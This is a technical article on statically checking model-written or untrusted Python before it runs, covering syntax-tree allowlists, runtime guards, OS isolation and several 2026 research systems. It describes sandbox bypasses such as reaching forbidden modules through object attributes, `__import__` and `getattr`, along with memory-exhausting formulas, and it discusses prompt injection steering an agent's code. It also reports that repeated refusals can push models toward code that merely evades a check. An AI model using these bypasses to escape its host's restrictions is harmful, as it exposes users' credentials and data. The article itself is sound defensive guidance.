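# Checking code before it runs: syntax-tree filters, import allowlists and how they are bypassed

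## How a program can be checked before it runs

Many programs run code that their developers did not write. A spreadsheet evaluates formulas that its users type in. A language model answers a question about a table by writing a few lines of Python, which the program that called the model then executes. The program that runs this code is called the *host*, a term that also covers the machine it runs on. The host usually has powers that the code should not have, such as reading private files or sending data over the network.

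Developers try to withhold those powers in several ways. A *static check* inspects the code without running it and rejects it if it contains something forbidden. A *runtime guard* restricts the code from inside the interpreter as it runs, for example by replacing the function that opens files with a stricter one. Both are *language-level restrictions*, because the parser or the interpreter enforces them. *Operating-system isolation* limits a whole process from outside, whatever language it runs. A *bypass* is code that passes a check but still does what the check's author wanted to prevent. A bypass that gives the code the powers of the host is an *escape*.

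Python makes a convenient example for all of this, because its standard library gives any program access to the interpreter's own parser.

### From source text to execution

These two lines print the square root of two, 1.4142135623730951:

```python
import math
print(math.sqrt(2))
```

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiles this text into bytecode, the compact instructions that it then executes. According to the *Compiler design* page of the Python Developer's Guide, it splits the text into tokens, parses the tokens into a syntax tree, turns the tree into a sequence of instructions, arranges those as a graph to optimise them, and emits the bytecode. Tokens are the words and punctuation of the language, such as `print`, an opening bracket, `math`, a dot and `sqrt`. The parser works on tokens, not single characters, according to CPython's internal documentation. Comments and the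 spacing within a line are gone by then.

The *syntax tree* (in full, abstract syntax tree or AST) is the structured form that the parser makes of the source text. Each node stands for one construct, such as an import, a call or an attribute access. Python's `ast` module can print the tree of any program, and for the two lines it looks like this:

```
Module(
    body=[
        Import(
            names=[
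                alias(name='math')]),
        Expr(
            value=Call(
                func=Name(id='print', ctx=Load()),
                args=[
                    Call(
                        func=Attribute(
                            value=Name(id='math', ctx=Load()),
                            attr='sqrt',
                            ctx=Load()),
                        args=[
                            Constant(value=2)])]))])
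```

The module's body has two statements. The first is an `Import` node with the name `math`. The second wraps a `Call` whose function is the name `print` and whose only argument is another `Call`. The inner call's function is an `Attribute` node, which represents the attribute `sqrt` of whatever `math` refers to when the program runs. `Load()` marks a name that the program reads rather than assigns or deletes.

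A check that reads this tree is less easily misled by spacing and quoted text than one that searches the source. `math . sqrt( 2 )` produces the same tree as `math.sqrt(2)`, apart from line and column positions, and the words "import os" inside a quoted string produce a `Constant` node, not an `Import` node. But the names in the tree are only strings. The parser does not check whether a module called `math` exists or has a `sqrt`, so misspelling the module as `maths` still produces a well-formed tree.

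Code that parses into a syntax tree may still be unable to run. According to the *ast* page of the Python documentation, `return 42` on its own parses but fails to compile, because a return statement must be inside a function. A large or complex enough string can also crash the interpreter during parsing, according to the same page. A host that parses hostile text in its main process therefore risks a crash before its check examines any nodes.

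The compiler turns the tree into bytecode. The listing below shows the important Python 3.14 instructions for the two lines, leaving out a few that only do bookkeeping. The stack is the pile of values the interpreter is working with.

```
IMPORT_NAME     math    find the module and push it on the stack
STORE_NAME      math    bind it to the name math
LOAD_NAME       print   look up print
LOAD_NAME       math    look up math
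LOAD_ATTR       sqrt    replace the module with its attribute sqrt
LOAD_SMALL_INT  2       push the number 2
CALL            1       call sqrt with one argument
CALL            1       call print with one argument
```

A developer could also write a check against bytecode, but the Python documentation's *dis* page, which describes the instructions, gives no guarantee that they will stay the same from one version to the next. The page's example, a function that returns the length of a list, fetches the list with `LOAD_FAST_BORROW` in the 3.14 edition and with `LOAD_FAST` in the 3.12 edition. The grammar of the syntax tree may also change with each release, but a reader can at least match the tree's nodes to the source line by line.

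Python resolves a name only during execution, when it reaches the instruction that uses it. The result depends on everything that has happened up to that moment. If an earlier line had been `print = str`, the second line would have the same tree but would print nothing. Most bypasses exploit this difference between a program's text and its behaviour.

### Names, modules and the import statement

The program can use `print` without an import because `print` is one of the *builtins*, the functions and types that Python supplies to every program. `LOAD_NAME` searches the local names, then the current module's global names, and finally the builtins. According to the Python documentation's *Execution model* page, the interpreter finds the builtins through an entry called `__builtins__` in the global namespace (a namespace is a mapping from names to objects). The functions `exec()` and `eval()`,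 which run a string as code, let the caller choose the global namespace. A host can therefore give the visiting code a shorter set of builtins, without `open` for instance, and this is a common form of runtime guard. However, it relies on `__builtins__`, which Python's developers regard as an implementation detail that users should leave alone.

A *module* is a unit of code with its own namespace, and at run time it is an object like any other. An *attribute* is a name that follows a dot. Programs do little with modules except fetch their attributes, which an old edition of the Python documentation describes as the only special operation that modules support. A module keeps its names in a dictionary, `__dict__`. *Python behind the scenes #11*, an article on the programming blog Ten Thousand Meters, demonstrates that this dictionary is also the global namespace in which the module's code runs.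 Any code with a reference to the module can therefore reach all its global names, including those of other modules that it has imported for its own use.

The `import` statement searches for a module and then binds the result to a name, according to *The import system* in the Python documentation. For `import math`, Python first looks in `sys.modules`, a cache of the modules that the process has already imported. If `math` is there, Python uses it and stops searching. Otherwise, Python tries a series of *finders*, objects that can locate modules inside the interpreter, on disk or elsewhere, and then a *loader* runs the module's code to fill its namespace.

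An import can run code, so a host that permits a module also permits whatever that module does as it loads. Refusing an import denies the untrusted code the module's name, but the module may well be in the process already, where the cache and other modules refer to it. Code can also import a module without an `import` statement, by calling the builtin function `__import__()` or the library function `importlib.import_module()`. Both use the same import machinery and appear in the syntax tree as ordinary calls.

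Anybody who restricts imports, or anything else, must use either a *denylist*, which refuses what it names and permits everything else, or an *allowlist*, which permits only what it names. A denylist of `os` and `subprocess`, two modules that can start other programs, still permits any module with similar powers that its author forgot. If the author of an allowlist forgets a module, the list blocks an import it should permit, which only inconveniences a user, who will probably report it.

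An allowlist of node types is a better default than a denylist because it rejects node types added in new versions of the language until someone has considered them. Python 3.14, for example, added template strings and two new node types for them, `TemplateStr` and `Interpolation`. A checker with a denylist from the year before would let both through unexamined. Even an allowlist doesn't control what code can reach through the things it permits, which in Python is a great deal.

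### What an object leads to

Everything a Python program handles, including code, is an object, which the Python documentation describes as having an identity, a type and a value. An object's type, or *class*, is also an object, and any program can retrieve it. For example, `type(2)` returns `int`. Functions hold references to other objects too. `math.sqrt.__self__` is the `math` module, so code that receives only the square-root function in effect has the whole module. A function written in Python holds a reference to the global namespace of the module that defined it.

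*Introspection* is a language's ability to examine its own objects, classes and running functions. Python cannot drop it because debuggers and testing tools depend on it, but it can let untrusted code reach things the host program meant to withhold. Michael Chermside, a contributor to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* page, gave the example of a host that gives the code one open file. The code can get the file's class and use it to open any other file. He was writing about Python 2, whose `file` class no longer exists, but code in Python 3 can still get from an object to its class. Python once shipped two modules for restricted execution, `rexec` and `Bastion`. Both had known holes, and a redesign of Python's classes made the problem worse. The developers withdrew the modules in version 2.3 because they gave a false sense of security.

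Some modules, such as Python's `ctypes`, provide a *native interface*, which lets code bypass the language and call compiled functions directly. Even if the host has replaced `open` with a safer version, the code can still open files by calling a compiled function that doesn't use the replacement.

### Processes, system calls and the kernel

A *process* is a running program together with the memory and permissions the operating system gives it. The operating system ordinarily prevents one process from reading another's memory, but it does not separate code within a single process this way. If a host runs visiting code with `exec()`, the two share one interpreter, one memory, and one set of open files and network connections.

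A process can calculate by itself, but for nearly anything beyond its own memory it has to make a *system call*, which is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file, send bytes or start a program. In the two lines above, `math.sqrt(2)` needs no system call because it is pure arithmetic. `print` leads to one that writes the text to the output. The import may need several to find and read the module's file, or none if the interpreter already contains `math`.

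The *kernel* is the core of the operating system and carries out or refuses system calls. It runs with privileges that ordinary processes lack, and the processor stops those processes from accessing the kernel's memory. The kernel allows or refuses a request based on the process and its permissions, regardless of Python's names and classes, so it treats a request to open a file the same way whether it came through `open`, through `ctypes` or from a program in another language. When the code runs in a virtual machine, a *hypervisor*, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, enforces a further boundary underneath the kernel. On the same Python Wiki page, Chermside proposed running untrusted Python in a separate process and restricting that process with the operating system's own features, which would make the sandbox as reliable as the operating system allowed.

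A limit can therefore act at three points on the way from source text to effect, with different information available at each.

| Limit | When it acts | What it can inspect in the two lines | A rule it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check | After parsing, before execution | Nodes and names: an import of `math`, a call to `print`, an attribute `sqrt` | Refuse every import except `math` |
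| Runtime guard | During execution, inside the interpreter | Actual objects: the module that the search found, the function behind the name `print` | Stop `print` after a thousand lines |
| Kernel | At each system call | The process and its request: write these bytes to this output | Refuse all network connections |

The static check is the only one of these that can reject a program before any of it runs, and it can identify the line the author needs to change. However, it has the least information to work with. The kernel acts on real requests, but it cannot distinguish good from bad uses of a permission by the same process.

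### Code written by a model

Restricted Python used to interest a fairly small group of people. The contributors to the wiki page had in mind uses such as a wiki whose readers could write small applications in it. Language models have made the need for it common. An *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, often works by writing a script and having its host run it. Workflow products, which firms use to connect their mail, databases and customer records, offer steps that run a snippet of code, and a model may have written the snippet. Often nobody reads the code before it runs, though it may contain a mistake or follow instructions that an outsider planted in an email or web page the model read.

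The way to run such a snippet with the least overhead is to call `exec()` in the existing process. The snippet starts at once, and its results come back as ordinary Python objects. But that process often also holds credentials, such as the database password, the keys to paid services and the token for the user's mailbox. Kernel limits on the process do little to protect these secrets, because the host program needs access to its database and the mailbox, and the snippet runs with the same permissions. Only the static check and the runtime guards then protect the secrets. If those fail, the snippet can read the password from the memory it shares with the host.

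## Deciding what the check has to stop

A check that refuses `import os` will stop a model that imports `os` out of habit, but it will hardly delay somebody who has read the check and is looking for another way to reach the same functions. Whether a check is good enough therefore depends on who controls what goes into the code, and a developer should settle that before writing any rules. The code may come from a well-meaning model that makes mistakes, a model steered by text that an outsider has planted in its input, or a hostile person or model who adapts to the check.

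### Mistakes, planted instructions and hostile authors

A model that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to disguise its code. If it deletes a file it should have left alone, it will probably call `os.remove`, because many Python programs delete files that way. A list that forbids the usual forms should catch most such accidents. The developer can measure how many it misses by running the check on a few thousand of the model's programs and reading a sample of those that pass. The miss rate should stay roughly the same as long as the model and its tasks don't change. But the check will not catch a mistake that uses only permitted constructs. Few lists would forbid anything in an infinite loop such as `while True: pass`, or in a line that averages the wrong column.

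*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in a model's input. If the model follows them, the outsider has in effect chosen what the code does without writing a line of it. Suppose that an assistant's job includes sending reports, so its host permits one function for that:

```python
send(report, to=address)
```

This line has the same syntax tree whether `address` belongs to the user's manager or to the outsider. A check can limit what the outsider can do by refusing functions that the task never needs, but it cannot detect whether the code uses the remaining functions for or against the user. The planted text may also contain code for the model to copy, in which case the outsider also chooses the exact form of the program and the host is checking code that an attacker wrote and the model passed on.

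A hostile author needs only one program to get through and can usually fail many times first. If the check is open source, the author can test variants on a private copy, where nobody sees the refusals. Miss rates from past programs don't predict how well the check will work against such an author, who will pick a program it misses. A developer should count on a static check of ordinary Python only to make the attack more laborious, though its log may also show that somebody is trying.

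### Three research systems and their checks

Three research systems from 2026 run a syntax-tree check on model-written code before executing it. In all three, the model writes code only to perform well at its task, and none of the papers describes an attempt to bypass the check.

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that a language model wrote for a simulated steel mill. Each controller is a Python function that sets the thickness to remove from a hot slab on each pass through the rollers, the wait between passes and the rolling speed. The researchers made 52 search runs, nearly all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then audited 174 controllers, 18 from the run that found the best one and 156 from a separate search.

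The audit has five layers, and the first consists of 29 syntax-tree checks in eight categories. Only six of the 29 concern security, such as those for imports, file access and the use of `exec` or `eval`. The rest check for ordinary defects, such as a missing return value or a division that might be by zero. Later layers calculate the range of possible outputs, use the theorem prover Z3 to prove as many of 11 written requirements as they can, and test the rest on 207 inputs. The whole audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, and none of the 174 controllers had an error-level finding. Z3 proved that, given valid inputs, every controller stays within the limits that the target and the mill set on how much thickness it can remove.

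Even so, the best controller stalled in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the conditions of the search. In one of them, it kept commanding a 0.5 mm pass, which the simulator treats as no pass at all, until the episode ended. It met all 11 safety requirements while doing so, because none of them required the slab to get thinner.

*SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about distance, direction and movement in images and video. It writes Python one piece at a time, in a session that keeps its variables between pieces. A checker refuses file and network access, `exec` and `eval`, and direct imports of the libraries that drive graphics processors. A second pass searches the code as text for method calls that write files, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`. Refused code never runs. The agent receives a message identifying the forbidden module, builtin or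 pattern, as it would receive an error message after a crash, and writes another version. With the model Gemma 4-31B, the agent averaged 59.9% on 20 benchmarks, 11.2 points more than an earlier agent, SpaceTools. These figures measure how well the agent answers questions, not what the checker caught or missed.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes a system that lets a coding agent rewrite a *harness*, the Python code that constructs a language model's prompts and interprets its answers. The system's check, AST-Guard, is mainly a denylist. It bans `os`, `subprocess`, `ctypes` and many other modules, 13 calls such as `open` and `getattr`, and eight attribute names such as `system` and `rmtree`. Its strictness depends on the domain. Harnesses that write program code or database queries must also follow a strict import allowlist, while those for mathematics may call `eval` and `compile`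 because they need to evaluate expressions. That is a large concession, since the syntax tree does not always show what is in the string that `eval` will run.

With AST-Guard, MoMHa's harnesses scored a perfect 1.00 for "code-structural" safety in all 17 domains, but this is weak evidence of security. As Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge, the result is built into the method, because the system discards any harness that fails the check and the score is based on almost the same rules. An earlier system without the guard averaged 0.62 over the seven domains where it wrote its own harnesses. It scored zero in two of them because its code did not parse, so the measure treats a program that cannot run as unsafe.

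The harnesses also run under limits on time, tokens and calls to the model. The paper's claim that the published ones "cannot perform filesystem or network operations" is stronger than the evidence supports, because none of the run-time limits it lists blocks access to files or the network. The claim therefore depends on a denylist that, as far as the paper reports, nobody has tried to defeat.

### Filters and vulnerability scanners

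Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL also perform static checks, but they are *vulnerability scanners*, which look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit in a program its owner trusts. The checks in the three research systems are *filters*, which are meant to protect the host from the program. A scanner placed in front of `exec()` may therefore let a harmful program through. For example, a script that deletes its user's photographs may have no vulnerability, because its author wrote it to delete them. A web application that pastes a visitor's text into a database query has a serious vulnerability, though it may import nothing unusual. The two kinds of tool overlap, since both commonly flag `eval` and Bandit works on the syntax tree, as a filter does. Semgrep matches patterns that resemble the source code, and CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces data from one function to another.

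*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how well alerts from Bandit and Semgrep identify insecure programs. The study used Python code that three models wrote for three benchmarks, and judged its security by means other than these alerts. The table gives the range across the models and counts only programs that worked. *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that at least one scanner flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged programs that were insecure.

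| Benchmark | Evidence of insecurity | Insecure programs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus: tasks based on common weaknesses | Failed a security test | 62.0–87.3% | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench: web applications | An attack succeeded | 41.0–66.7% | 32.4–87.5% | 38.6–70.0% |
| RiskyPy: tasks chosen because scanners flag the solutions | Verdict of a language model | 45.5–58.0% | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

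The precision is less impressive when compared with the share of all programs that were insecure. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 41.0% of all its working applications, so an alert did not indicate greater danger. The highest recall on that benchmark, 87.5%, comes from a model with only 12 working applications. The RiskyPy figures are less certain than the others because they depend on a judge model. It agreed with each of two software engineers on a little under three-quarters of 50 programs, though the engineers agreed with each other on only 66%.

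Lunghi and colleagues did not test CodeQL, which is too slow to run after every line, as their method requires. They cite earlier work in which CodeQL's and Semgrep's results on model-written code often differed from experts' judgments, but they give no error rate to include in the table.

These rates do not apply to filters. A filter can easily find every `import socket` in a program, whereas a scanner has to determine whether a whole application is open to attack. Still, the low recall on SecEvalPlus is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as permission to run a program.

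The same study suggests a risk in sending refusals back to a model, as SpatialClaw does. The researchers passed the alerts to the models so that they could correct their code. On RiskyPy, they tested four ways of doing this on each of the three models and compared the results with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and raised no alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two. A host that asks for new versions until one passes is selecting for code that passes. The new version may have dropped the dangerous operation, or it may perform it in a way the check does not recognise, even if the model is not hostile. A filter's messages could well have the same effect, although Cho and colleagues did not measure it.

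### What wrong refusals cost

When Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced their usual coding agent with other models, GPT-5.4 wrote harnesses that called `getattr`. AST-Guard rejected them in two of the three test domains, mathematics and coding, and the system fell back on a basic harness. GPT-5.4 scored about zero in both domains on a measure that combines accuracy, safety and token cost. The usual model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.103 in mathematics and 0.606 in coding. Mukherjee and Tanjim do not say whether any of the rejected calls would have done harm. The system only logs a rejected candidate and moves on, so from the scores alone GPT-5.4 would seem unable to do the work.

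Banning `getattr` makes it harder to get around a list of forbidden attribute names. `getattr(table, "total")` fetches the same attribute as `table.total`, but it takes the name as an ordinary string, which a program can build while it runs. The list alone does little to stop an author who can do that. A non-malicious model will mostly use `getattr` for routine work, so banning it mainly causes wrong refusals. Whether the rule is worth having depends on which author the developer expects.

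Wrong findings can also come from faults in the checking tool. One security check that Siboni and colleagues used gave warnings about helper functions because it did not recognise names defined inside a controller. Mistakes in their test inputs also made 22 of the 174 controllers appear to break requirements that they in fact met. The researchers found these faults only when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and they corrected the test inputs before producing their final results.

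A check that wrongly rejects code can do harm even when it explains why. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its own container, and one Semgrep rule flags that setting. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule flagged the code and the unguided program had worked, the models removed the setting anyway, which left the server unreachable from outside.

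Harmful programs are usually rare, so even an accurate check can be wrong most of the time it refuses a program. Suppose one program in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful programs and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. Out of 100,000 programs, it will correctly refuse 90 and wrongly refuse 1,998, so only about 4% of its refusals are right. People who run into such a check every day will ask for exceptions, and each exception also applies to harmful programs.

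### Questions to answer before writing the rules

When a model writes code, everyone whose text it reads counts as an author too. If an assistant reads mail from strangers, that includes those strangers, however well the model behaves. A company's own model working on the company's own tables is a much easier case, as long as it has no access to the web.

An inventory of what the process can reach should cover files, network connections, passwords in memory and credentials in environment variables, the named settings that a process receives when it starts. Taking something out of reach is often simpler than forbidding every way of getting at it. Mukherjee and Tanjim start their harnesses with an environment that contains only `PATH`, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs, so a harness that got past AST-Guard would have no passwords to read in its environment variables.

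If a check wrongly passes one program in 100,000, a host that runs 10,000 programs a day can expect a failure every ten days. This is tolerable if a failure spoils a temporary copy of a table, but not if it exposes the database password. When the author is hostile, this calculation has no miss rate to use, so the developer has to assume that a program will get through and work out what it could access.

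The answers should lead to a requirement about the code's effects rather than its syntax. If a model analyses a copy of a sales table in a process without credentials, the requirement might be that its code rarely wastes more than a minute of computing time. A static check and a timer may be enough for that. For a service that runs its customers' snippets, the requirement might be that no snippet can read another customer's data, even if its author has studied the check, and a list of banned names cannot guarantee that.

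## Writing a checker that reads the syntax tree

The less of a language a task needs, the easier it is to check code for that task. Suppose that an invoicing program has a box in which users type formulas such as `(2 + 4) * 7`, and that Python calculates the answers. The formulas need numbers, brackets and a few operators but no imports, files or loops, so a checker can refuse nearly everything else in Python. This one permits ten node types:

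```python
import ast

ALLOWED = {ast.Expression, ast.Constant, ast.BinOp, ast.UnaryOp,
           ast.Add, ast.Sub, ast.Mult, ast.Div, ast.Pow, ast.USub}

def check(source):
    if len(source) > 200:
        raise ValueError("The formula is too long")
    tree = ast.parse(source, mode="eval")
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if type(node) not in ALLOWED:
            raise ValueError(f"{type(node).__name__} is not allowed")
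        if type(node) is ast.Constant and type(node.value) not in (int, float):
            raise ValueError("Only numbers are allowed")
    return compile(tree, "<formula>", "eval")
```

The host runs a formula with `eval(check(formula))`. If `check` raises any exception, including a parser error, the host should refuse the formula.

### The order of the steps

The length limit comes first because parsing can crash. In *Warn that compile() can crash when compiling to an AST object*, Cannon attributes this to the limited depth of the interpreter's stack. Even code without brackets can be nested deeply enough to exhaust the stack. Python reads `1+2+3` as `(1+2)+3`, so each additional plus sign adds a level to the tree.

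Each level of the tree takes up at least one character, so the 200-character limit also keeps the tree to about 200 levels. A checker for whole programs has to accept longer text, so it should parse in a child process, where a crash does not also crash the host, and then measure the depth of the tree.

With `mode="eval"`, the parser accepts only a single expression, so a statement such as `import os` is a syntax error. `ast.walk` then returns every node in the tree, including operator nodes, and the loop rejects any node whose type is not in the set.

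Many checkers use `ast.NodeVisitor` instead. This class calls a separate method for each type of node, such as `visit_Call` for calls, and falls back on `generic_visit` for types without their own method. *My stab at safe python evaluation* (njvack, 2012) puts the allowlist in `generic_visit`, so that an unlisted type raises an error. According to the Python documentation, if a node type has its own method, the visitor skips the node's children unless that method visits them. A `visit_Call` that only tests the function's name would therefore leave the arguments unchecked.

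For some nodes, the checker must inspect the value as well as the node type. A `Constant` can hold a string, and multiplying a string by a large number can fill the memory, so the checker accepts only integers and floating-point numbers. It compares exact types because `True` would pass an `isinstance` test for integers.

Finally, `check` compiles the tree it has just examined. If it returned the text for the host to pass to `eval`, Python would parse the text again, and the second tree might differ from the first. The text may be in a file that has changed, or the code may run under another version of Python. `ast.parse` has an option to imitate an older grammar, but it is documented only as a "best-effort" attempt. If the code must be sent to another process as text, the check should run in that process.

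### Six formulas

Every tree has an `Expression` node at its root, which the table leaves out.

| Formula | Nodes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `(2 + 4) * 7` | `BinOp` with `Mult`, `BinOp` with `Add`, three `Constant` nodes | Permitted; the answer is 42 |
| `"ab" * 3` | `BinOp` with `Mult`, two `Constant` nodes | Refused: one constant is a string |
| `total * 1.2` | `BinOp` with `Mult`, `Name` with `Load`, `Constant` | Refused: `Name` is not on the list |
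| `(2 + 4).__class__` | `Attribute` with `Load`, `BinOp` with `Add`, two `Constant` nodes | Refused: `Attribute` is not on the list |
| `__import__("os")` | `Call`, `Name` with `Load`, `Constant` | Refused: `Call` is not on the list |
| `9**9**9**9` | Three `BinOp` nodes with `Pow`, four `Constant` nodes | Permitted; exhausts the machine |

In *safe eval of moderately simple math expressions*, a contributor to the Python mailing list tried the sum, the attribute access and the import call on a similar checker, which accepted and rejected the same ones. A formula that passes the check can still fail when it runs. For example, `1 / 0` passes, and the host has to handle the error.

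### Formulas that exhaust the machine

Python evaluates a chain of powers from right to left. In the last formula, `9**9` is 387,420,489, and 9 to that power has about 370 million digits. Python would then have to raise 9 to the power of this result, and no computer could store the answer. Python's integers have no maximum size, so the interpreter keeps working until it runs out of memory or somebody stops it. The formula's syntax tree contains only the kinds of nodes that ordinary formulas need.

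Limiting each exponent to a constant no greater than 10 does not prevent huge results, because powers can also nest on the left. In `((9**10)**10)**10`, each further power multiplies the number of digits by about ten. Nine powers in total produce nearly a billion digits from a formula of fewer than 60 characters.

Removing `Pow` from the list does work. Without it, a formula of 200 characters can produce an integer of a few hundred digits at most. If users need powers, the checker can turn every constant into a floating-point number by adding one line at the end of its loop:

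```python
        if type(node) is ast.Constant:
            node.value = float(node.value)
```

A floating-point number has a fixed size, so the formula now fails at once with an overflow error. Formulas have at most 200 characters and no loops, so they all finish quickly, but whole numbers above about nine quadrillion are no longer exact. This fix also depends on compiling the checked tree, since the original text still contains integers.

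A host can also evaluate the tree itself, one node at a time, and test the values as they arise. The evaluator in Fairhead's *SimpleEval* (2013) looks up each node's type in a table of functions and rejects the node if its type isn't there. Before calculating a power, it rejects any base or exponent above 4,000,000. It also limits strings to 100,000 characters when a formula joins or repeats them. These limits still allow formulas that need a lot of computation, since 4,000,000 to the power of 4,000,000 has about 26 million digits, and a formula can calculate it repeatedly. According to simpleeval's documentation, the limit only makes endless expressions "somewhat harder" to write.

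Such an evaluator is slower than compiled code, though this hardly matters for short formulas. asteval, a library that runs a subset of Python this way for mathematical work, was about four times slower than Python in its developers' preliminary tests.

### Adding features

Users of an invoicing program will soon want to write `price * quantity`. To support variables, the checker must allow two more node types, `Name` and `Load`. It can still reject `Store` and `Del`, which mark names being assigned or deleted. A name can refer to anything in the namespace that the host supplies or, if it isn't there, to any builtin, so the checker must compare each `Name` with a list of variables allowed in that formula.

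The values of the variables matter as well. Multiplying a Python object calls a method of its class, so `price * 2` may run whatever code that class defines for multiplication. If the host supplies only floating-point numbers, the line can only multiply. Integer variables would bring back the problem with powers.

A call is more dangerous than a variable because the function runs code that the checker has not inspected, with all the host's permissions. The function in a `Call` node can be any expression, such as an item from a list or the result of another call, so the checker should accept only a `Name` on a separate list of allowed functions. If it also rejects `Starred` and `keyword` nodes, each argument is a single positional value, so the checker can count them.

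The developer has to consider what each permitted function returns. `round(9.0)` returns an integer, so four calls to `round` joined by `**` would recreate the enormous power, even though every constant in the formula is a floating-point number. The host can avoid this by supplying its own `round` that converts the result back to floating point. Some functions should never be permitted. Fairhead's evaluator will not start if the host makes `eval`, `getattr`, `open` or any of about ten others available to formulas, and it gives the message that the function "is a really bad idea".

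Allowing attribute access is a larger step still, because code can get from almost any object to its class and often much further. A denylist of attribute names is hard to complete. Fairhead refuses names that begin with an underscore or `func_`, along with eight others. One of the eight is `gi_frame`, which exposes the data of the running code in a generator (a function that produces values one at a time). RestrictedPython, a package that compiles a limited form of Python, kept a similar list. Its developers found that the list lacked three names belonging to asynchronous generators and added them, according to the package's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15*.

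An allowlist of attributes is safer, and the checker in the library kwutil has one that is empty by default. However, a static check can't determine whether `order.total` is harmless, because that depends on the object `order` refers to when the code runs. The check can at least require each attribute to directly follow a listed variable, so that `order.total` passes and `order.customer.account` does not. The host must then ensure that the listed attributes of those variables hold only harmless values.

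An evaluator can test the actual objects. Fairhead credits a user, Byambadalai, with reporting that code could break out by reaching modules and forbidden functions through the attributes of permitted objects. The current version checks the result of every node and refuses any module or forbidden function, even inside a list or dictionary.

Function definitions turn formulas into programs. The parser has to accept statements, and the list needs at least `Module`, `FunctionDef`, `arguments`, `arg` and `Return`. If the list also includes `IfExp`, the node for a conditional expression, these two lines pass:

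```python
def f(n):
    return f(n - 1) + f(n - 1) if n else 1
```

Each call makes two more until `n` reaches zero, so `f(60)` would make more than two quintillion calls, although they never nest more than 61 deep. Limiting the code's length or the syntax tree's depth does not help, and no general check can calculate how long such programs will run. The host needs a limit on the process's running time, which the operating system can enforce.

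A rule that checks only `Call` and `Name` nodes also misses some calls and names in definitions. A *decorator*, a line such as `@register` above a function, calls `register` without a `Call` node, so the checker should require the function's `decorator_list` to be empty. The names of functions and their parameters are plain strings in the tree, not `Name` nodes, and need a separate test. Otherwise the code could define its own `round` in place of the host's. Similarly, if the list permits `match` statements, the pattern `Point(x=0)` reads the attribute `x` without an `Attribute` node. asteval avoids some of this work by leaving out decorators, generators, `lambda` and classes. It also doesn't support imports, which need their own rules.

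### When Python changes

An allowlist of node types rejects new types automatically, but a new version of Python can also change the meaning of an old type. One example is the lazy import in Python 3.15, the October 2026 release. According to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*, `lazy import json` postpones loading the module until the program first uses it. In the tree, this is an ordinary `Import` node with an extra field, `is_lazy`. At run time, Python calls a new builtin, `__lazy_import__`, instead of `__import__`, so a host that had replaced `__import__` with a stricter function would have lost that protection. RestrictedPython now refuses lazy imports explicitly.

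The other example is `[*x for x in seq]`, which joins several lists into one. It reuses the `Starred` node where Python previously did not allow it. RestrictedPython normally inserts a guard function wherever code loops over an object, but the new form looped over `x` without calling the guard. RestrictedPython's developers found both cases by reviewing the changes to the language, and the package now rejects this form too.

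A checker can detect some of these changes when it starts. In Python 3.13 and later, every node class has a dictionary, `_field_types`, that maps its fields to their types. Comparing this with a saved copy would reveal `is_lazy`, but would miss the new use of `Starred` in a list comprehension, because the definition already permitted any expression there. Refusing to run on a version of Python that nobody has reviewed is safer.

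Removing node types from Python can also weaken a check. Older versions had separate node types for numbers and strings, `Num` and `Str`, which Python 3.14 removed in favour of `Constant`. A reference to `ast.Num` now raises an error, so the developer will notice. But a visitor that tests strings in a `visit_Str` method will run without an error and never call that method, according to the Python documentation.

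### ast.literal_eval

The host often needs only data, such as a list of prices that a model has written in Python's notation. The standard library function `ast.literal_eval` can read this data. It accepts strings, bytes, numbers, tuples, lists, dictionaries, sets, `True`, `False`, `None` and `Ellipsis`. It builds the value from the syntax tree without running any code, so it does not look up names or call functions that appear in the text.

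`ast.literal_eval` has to accept some arithmetic because Python parses `-1` as a minus sign applied to 1, and the complex number `1+2j` as a sum. Coghlan (2017), in *ast.literal_eval supports non-literals in Python 3*, explained that the function permits operators only for these cases. But at the time it would add and subtract any numbers, so the date `2017-10-10` without quotation marks came out as 1997. Storchaka (2018) made the function stricter in the same discussion.

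Python's documentation used to recommend `literal_eval` for safely evaluating strings from untrusted sources. About seven weeks after Storchaka's stricter version, his *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST* (2018) showed that a sum of 200,000 zeros crashed the interpreter. Python's developers judged that the crash would take too much work to fix, and eventually withdrew the recommendation in CPython's *Drop the safety claim from ast.literal_eval docs*. The documentation now warns that a fairly small input can exhaust the memory or the stack, and that some inputs take excessive processor time. It recommends against calling the function on untrusted data.

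The old wording probably misled some developers. According to another message in *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST*, Python's `dbm.dumb` module, a simple database, had switched from `eval` to `literal_eval`, and developers might have concluded that opening an untrusted database was safe. The change prevented a database file from running code, but a malicious file could still crash the program.

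Python's developers also disagreed about whether to use the full parser for such a small job. nascheme (2017) objected that it exposes far too much complicated code to an attacker, and that walking the tree afterwards to decide whether it is safe is "also scary". asteval's developers favour the same parser because it reads valid Python correctly, which avoids whole classes of mistakes that a home-made parser might contain. This is a strong argument when the language is as large as theirs. For plain data, the host can avoid the question by asking for JSON, which is simpler, has its own small parser, and is as easy for a model to write as a Python list.

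### Text patterns and bytecode

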